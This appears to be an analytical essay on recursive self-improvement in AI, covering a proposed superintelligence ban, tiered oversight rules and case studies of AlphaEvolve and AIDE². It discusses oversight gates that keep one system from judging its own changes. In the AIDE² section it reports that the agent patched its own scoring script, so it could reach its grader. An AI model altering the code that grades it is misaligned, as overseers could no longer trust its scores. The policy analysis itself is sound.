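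Anthropic's conduct in 2026 only partly fits this prediction. It revised the threshold twice in four months, but then declared in November that it had met the revised version. That is to its credit, but the declaration had little downside for the company, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do if crossing the threshold meant stopping.

Outsiders could judge these decisions better if they saw the evidence. METR saw a great deal of it, but only on Anthropic's terms. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A law could instead give inspectors regular access, which would be more useful than a single disclosure because the answer can change within a few months.

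### A ban on superintelligence

A US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would write a boundary into criminal law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that they had not yet released the full text.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. One is AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in many kinds of task, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. The act would ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system. Individuals who tried could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

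Both definitions depend on capability, not on how fast AI research is going, how much of it AI does or which channel an improvement comes through. The first is also broader than the bill's title suggests, because it includes systems that merely match people, which most researchers would call AGI.

That definition could cover an office assistant that does as well as people at a wide range of desk jobs but has never worked on AI. The magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI. But a system that was brilliant at designing training algorithms and poor at everything else could fall outside both definitions, in which case the ban would apply only to its successor, when that successor was already dangerous.

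Sanders and Casar have an answer to each objection. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, gives the bill's purpose as preventing "machines humans cannot control". If that is the aim, it hardly matters whether the office assistant does AI research. The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had rules in place, and the agency would monitor leading systems throughout their development. These measures would address the algorithm designer only if "advanced" covers narrow systems and the later rules do too.

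The phrase about easy modification is also hard to apply, because a new scaffold can greatly improve a model's results, as it did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A developer's legal model might therefore exceed the limit when run with somebody else's scaffold. Because violations could lead to prison, the bill would have to specify whether to test the model alone or with the best scaffold anyone could build for it.

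According to Reason, in November Casar also called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban is attractive because it could apply before a dangerous system exists. But "AI that builds better AI" could mean any of the four tests. Under the loosest test, an engineer who asked Claude to fix a bug in a training program would be breaking the law. Under the strictest, a lab could legally run a very fast loop as long as a manager approved each new model. The choice of test decides whether the ban covers every leading lab or none of them, which is a reason not to leave it for a regulator to settle later, as supporters might suggest.

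### Rules about how a company sets up the loop

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to develop such details. The institute, a US non-profit, sees broad agreement that systems capable of recursive self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus" about what it should be. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first article in a series from the institute, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

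A rule about configurations would depend on how a company sets up its AI systems: what they may change, which resources they can use and who checks the results. A detailed proposal along these lines is in Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), a July commentary on a Chinese business news site. It criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for basing their rules on capability and catastrophic risk without breaking the loop into parts. It proposes five tiers:

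| Tier | What the AI does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed target | Isolation from other systems, and stored logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Limited resources and permissions, and compulsory outside tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research process | A special licence and continuous audits |
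| 5 | Achieves full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development, with top-level security and joint international assessment of every experiment |

The commentary adds four "gates", which limit what the AI may modify, restrict which key resources it may use, prevent any one system from running the whole loop, and require human approval for every major change.

The gate that splits up the loop looks the most practical. An inspector could check a company's permissions and logs to see whether the system that proposes a change also judges it. Anthropic's threshold, by contrast, requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI. But a company could satisfy the gate with two copies of the same model, so the rule would also have to define a separate system.

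The tiers would be harsh on some small projects. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine propose new features and rewrite their own code, which probably puts them in tier 3. A university team would need outside tests before doing similar work. Defenders could say that teams should build the habit of testing now, while the systems are still weak and the tests are cheap.

The opposite error could be much more serious. Suppose a company has thousands of engineers, each with an AI assistant that gives ordinary help, and together they double the pace of progress. Each use on its own belongs in tier 1 and faces no extra limits. Defenders could answer that tier 4 applies to the research process as a whole, so the company would need a licence once AI did most of it. Someone would then have to add up the tasks and decide which ones the AI really did. The regulator would need a figure like Anthropic's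 26%, preferably one not produced by Claude.

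## Compare the schemes on the same cases

A regulator who counts AI-led tasks and a forecaster who counts chips could study the same project and classify it differently. Sometimes one of them has the facts wrong, but often they want to know different things. Three cases help tell these situations apart: AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent; AIDE², a Weco AI system in which one agent rewrites another; and an AI company that spends the revenue from its models on chips.

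### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of the same name that works out how to improve whatever people assign it. A user supplies a starting program and a scoring function. Gemini models propose changes to the program, the scoring function tests each new version, and a database of the results supplies examples for later prompts. Google has used the agent on several parts of its own computing, and three of the results each belong to a different channel.

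The first case is a training kernel, a small program that does one heavy calculation on a chip. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into blocks. With the new rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the one Google's experts had written, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. The work took days instead of the months engineers would have needed.

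The second case is data-centre scheduling. When a machine runs out of memory, new jobs can't use any processors it has to spare. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for choosing which machine gets each job. Google tested the formula in a simulator and then introduced it across its data centres, where it recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

The third case is an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's AI chip. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from it, the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google put the change into an upcoming TPU. But Google's later-stage design tools also found this improvement independently.

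Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the agent was a regular tool for designing the next TPUs by May 2026. The chip channel therefore extends beyond one circuit, though the company gives no figure for how much better the chips are.

### AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE² as two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets some code, a score to raise and a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's own code. Each new version works on a set of AI research tasks, and its grade is its average score on data it couldn't see while working. It replaces the current version only if its grade is higher.

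The main run lasted eight days. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The production agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two more runs kept two and four rewrites.

The researchers then tried the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in choosing the rewrites:

| Held-out test | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-tuned agent |
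|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, programming contests | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning competitions | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench, research code | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2, weather forecasting | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent's lead over the human-tuned one is convincing on ALE-Bench. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the lead is small enough that it could be due to chance, and the weather result comes from a single task with three runs per agent. Matching two years of engineering in eight days is still impressive, although the human-tuned agent itself did the rewriting.

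The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the research agent on Gemini 3 Flash throughout the main run, and neither model's weights changed. The outer agent's code, the budgets and the rule for keeping a rewrite also stayed fixed. The gains came from changes to the research agent's scaffold. For example, the starting agent kept refining its best attempt, while the final agent divided its effort among several strategies.

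The tests were slightly less fixed than the design suggests. One task's scoring script crashed whenever any test case failed, and the final agent contains a patch for this. The patch looks like an honest repair, but it means the agent could reach part of the code that graded it.

### The classifications

In the third case, only some of the chips train the next model, and no AI has to do any research.

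Chen and colleagues place AlphaEvolve under the research process themselves. The other entries apply each scheme's definitions to the cases.

| Scheme | AlphaEvolve | AIDE² | Revenue spent on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is improved | Successors, and other systems in Google's data centres | One system, the research agent | Successors, if the chips train them |
| Input | Kernel: software. Circuit: chip technology. Scheduling: software that frees computing power | Software | None of the three loops |
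| Part of software | Kernel: training algorithms. Others: none | Post-training enhancement, or use of compute at run time | None |
| Part of the agent | None for these three gains | Scaffold | None |
| Activity improved, and who checks | Research process, human on the loop | Research process, human on the loop | None |
| Feedback loop | Kernel: core loop. Others: more computing power | Core loop, if someone uses the agent to improve models | Economic loop |
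| AI's role in the work | Chooses the method | Chooses the method | None in the purchase |
| Any feedback? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if earning money counts |
| Recursive gain? | Not tested | Tested, inconclusive | Not tested |
| Self-sustaining acceleration? | Not shown | Not shown | Depends on all the loops together |
| Full autonomy? | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's speed threshold | Can count towards it | Can count towards it | Excluded |
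| Huxiu's five tiers | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | None |

### Disagreements about facts and about purpose

Under each scheme, people set AlphaEvolve's goal and the agent chose the method. Sorting by input gives AlphaEvolve three entries, while Chen and colleagues give it only one. Readers of their survey want to know how AlphaEvolve works, and one entry is enough because it works in much the same way each time. A forecaster also needs to know when each gain arrives, and a kernel can help in the next training run while a circuit has to wait for a new chip. More evidence wouldn't settle this disagreement, because the schemes serve different purposes.

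The agent surveys also disagree about whether AlphaEvolve improves itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* counts an agent as self-improving only if running it produces a lasting change to its own weights or scaffold. A faster kernel for training Gemini does not itself change either. It could help AlphaEvolve later, when a new Gemini model replaces the one it uses, but Novikov and colleagues say this loop takes months and describe the gains so far as moderate.

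However, AlphaEvolve can rewrite some of its own prompt instructions during a run, and it did worse on a matrix problem without this ability. Gao and colleagues' labels for it (prompts, tools and architecture) describe how the agent searches, not what Google gained.

The value of the TPU circuit is a question of fact. The 2025 paper calls the change simple and says other tools found it too. In the 2026 update, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describes a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the next TPUs. These may be two different circuits. If they are the same, engineers could measure the value of AlphaEvolve's change by comparing the finished chip design with and without it.

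AIDE² is easier to place, since it changes the scaffold of one system and nobody disputes that this is software. The dispute is over whether it counts as "recursive self-improvement". Srikanth and colleagues use the term because each accepted rewrite becomes the version that the next round edits. But the agent doing the editing never changes in the main run. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) doesn't count a system as self-improving if a separate agent improves the one that does the tasks. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, is stricter and reserves the term for an AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on.

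*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* uses a more permissive definition, which would probably include AIDE² because the research agent's own results guide lasting changes to it, even though another agent writes those changes. The disagreement is about terminology, since everyone agrees about which agent edits which. The strict definitions still matter for a forecast, because an editor that never changes doesn't get better at finding improvements.

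Srikanth and colleagues tested whether the improved agent would make a better editor, in what they call an ignition test. They put the best version from the first 50 steps in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-tuned agent. Each did three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point, and their average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The new agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-tuned one, but three runs each are too few to show a real difference.

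By Sunehag's standard, the test compared the right two agents. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that researchers should try several starting systems where they can and check that the new improver makes a positive gain. Otherwise it could beat the other improver while still making the system worse. Weco used only one starting system and says a decisive test would cost too much.

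Most of the table's entries for the revenue case are empty. A survey of agent designs doesn't need to cover this case, but its absence is a gap in Forethought's input scheme, because people use that scheme for forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues include the case because a forecaster needs to account for every cause of progress, while Anthropic's threshold excludes it because the policy covers only automated research.

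How much the revenue matters is a separate, factual question. Suppose a company spends $6 billion of revenue on chips and uses half of them to serve customers. That leaves $3 billion worth for research and training. If investors would have paid for $2 billion of that anyway, the revenue added $1 billion. The company's accounts might show the $6 billion and the $3 billion, but the $2 billion is a guess.

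### Four standards for judging a scheme

A good scheme should have a place for every case, and its categories shouldn't overlap. An analyst should also be able to measure which category a case belongs to, and the categories should still apply when the technology changes. None of the schemes does well on all four criteria.

Only two of the schemes have a natural place for all three cases. One classifies by what is improved, and the other by which feedback loop the gain passes through. The input scheme would also fit all three if it had a fourth category, money. The four tests of recursion can be applied to any case, but for two of these cases nobody knows the answers to the most interesting tests.

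Categories overlap most in the schemes that divide software or an agent into parts. For example, AIDE²'s new search strategy can correctly be labeled both an enhancement to a finished model and a better way to use computing power at run time. The tests of recursion overlap too, but they are meant to allow a case to pass several. Overlap is most harmful when someone adds up the categories, because the same improvement can be counted more than once.

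The part of an agent that changed is the easiest thing to measure, because anyone with the code can compare two versions. But the code doesn't show which changes helped. For example, the final AIDE² agent has a rule for avoiding attempts that scored high by luck, but when the researchers replayed the held-out runs, the rule had never changed which attempt the agent chose. Loops are the hardest to measure, because an arrow is easy to draw but estimating its strength can take a year of confidential data. AI's share of the work is in between, since a company can count tasks but someone has to judge who led them.

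The agent categories will probably go out of date first. Much of what AIDE² improved was how the agent handled long prompts, and some of the starting agent's runs ended early because the prompt grew longer than the model could read at once. If future models keep learning while they work, they may store the same lessons in their weights, which would make the distinction between memory and model much less useful. The stages in Anthropic's history of its own work, such as "chatbots" and "coding agents", will go out of date for the same reason. The history's distinction between choosing a method and choosing a goal should last much longer, as should the distinction between software and chips.

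### Common errors

An analyst can easily count one gain in two channels. On ALE-Bench, the final AIDE² agent's prompts were about 50 times shorter than the starting agent's, which made each model call cheaper. Every run had the same $5 limit, so the agent spent the savings on extra attempts, and its higher score already includes their effect. Recording the higher score as better research and the cheaper calls as a separate efficiency gain would count the savings twice.

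It is easy to make the same mistake in the revenue case. If a company spends 20% more and gets 20% more chips, its computing power has grown by 20%. Someone who enters "spending" and "chips" as separate factors will multiply 1.2 by 1.2 and report 44% growth. A forecaster could also count the scheduling formula twice, once as better software and once as extra computing power.

Another error is to treat a gain in one component as a gain in the whole system. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. Since total training time fell by 1%, the kernel must have accounted for roughly 5% of it. If Google used the saving to train for longer, effective compute would rise by about 1%. By Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 15 index points for a tenfold increase, that would add about 0.06 points, or less than two days of progress at the recent rate. The faster kernel probably saved Google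 a lot of money, but 23% is a very poor measure of how much faster AI is improving.

Srikanth and colleagues measured this kind of loss directly. They had agents write fast kernels and then put them into programs that train small models. In 55% of 38 test cases, the starting agent's kernel looked faster by itself but then crashed or lost more than half of its speedup in the training program. The final agent's kernel failed in one of these ways in 32% of cases, compared with 39% for the human-tuned agent's.

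A scaffold's gain can also depend on the model inside it. On MLE-Bench, the final AIDE² scaffold clearly helped Gemini 3 Flash but made little difference to the stronger Claude Fable 5. A forecaster who assumed each new model would get the full benefit would overestimate progress.

The last error is to mistake AI's share of the work for its causal effect. AlphaEvolve did all the work of finding the TPU circuit change in the 2025 paper, but if the later design tools would have made the same change, its work had almost no effect on the finished chip. A small share of the work can also have a large effect. The scheduling formula is seven lines of code, a negligible share of what Google's engineers write, and it frees 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

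Anthropic's figure of more than 80% AI-written code has the same problem. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that the company's developers still have to check this code line by line. It quotes the researcher Yang as saying that this isn't yet genuine recursive self-improvement, partly because a loop may stop after one round if the AI can't tell whether its own work is good. To estimate the AI's causal effect, an analyst has to consider what would have happened without it. A person or an ordinary program might have done the same thing a week later.

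### Which scheme to use

Start by writing down each gain separately, with the system that got better and the organisation that controls it. AlphaEvolve needs at least three lines. Then choose a scheme according to the question:

1. **For a forecast, sort by input and then trace the loops.** In a July note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham say that forecasting capabilities is why they care about recursive self-improvement at all. Add a category for money, record the delay before each gain arrives, and use gains measured on the whole system. AlphaEvolve's kernel goes in as 1%, not 23%.

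2. **For a literature review, sort by the part of the agent that changes and by who checks the change.** Allow a paper to have several labels, and record separately whether the agent doing the improving also improves. That one extra column would separate the main AIDE² run from its ignition test.

3. **For a risk threshold, choose a test of recursion and state its baseline.** A test of speed suits a rule about sudden progress, while a rule about human control should depend on which decisions people still make. Try the wording on all three cases before adopting it.

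4. **For a question about who gains power, sort by input and name the owner at every step.** Forethought expects AI-driven chip research to spread power among many companies, but Google designs its own TPUs, trains Gemini and runs the data centres, so it can keep much of the gain in all three. Weco owns its agent's code but depends on models from Anthropic and Google, and either could raise its prices. In the revenue case, the list has to include the customers, the investors and the chip suppliers, since any of them could stop the next purchase.
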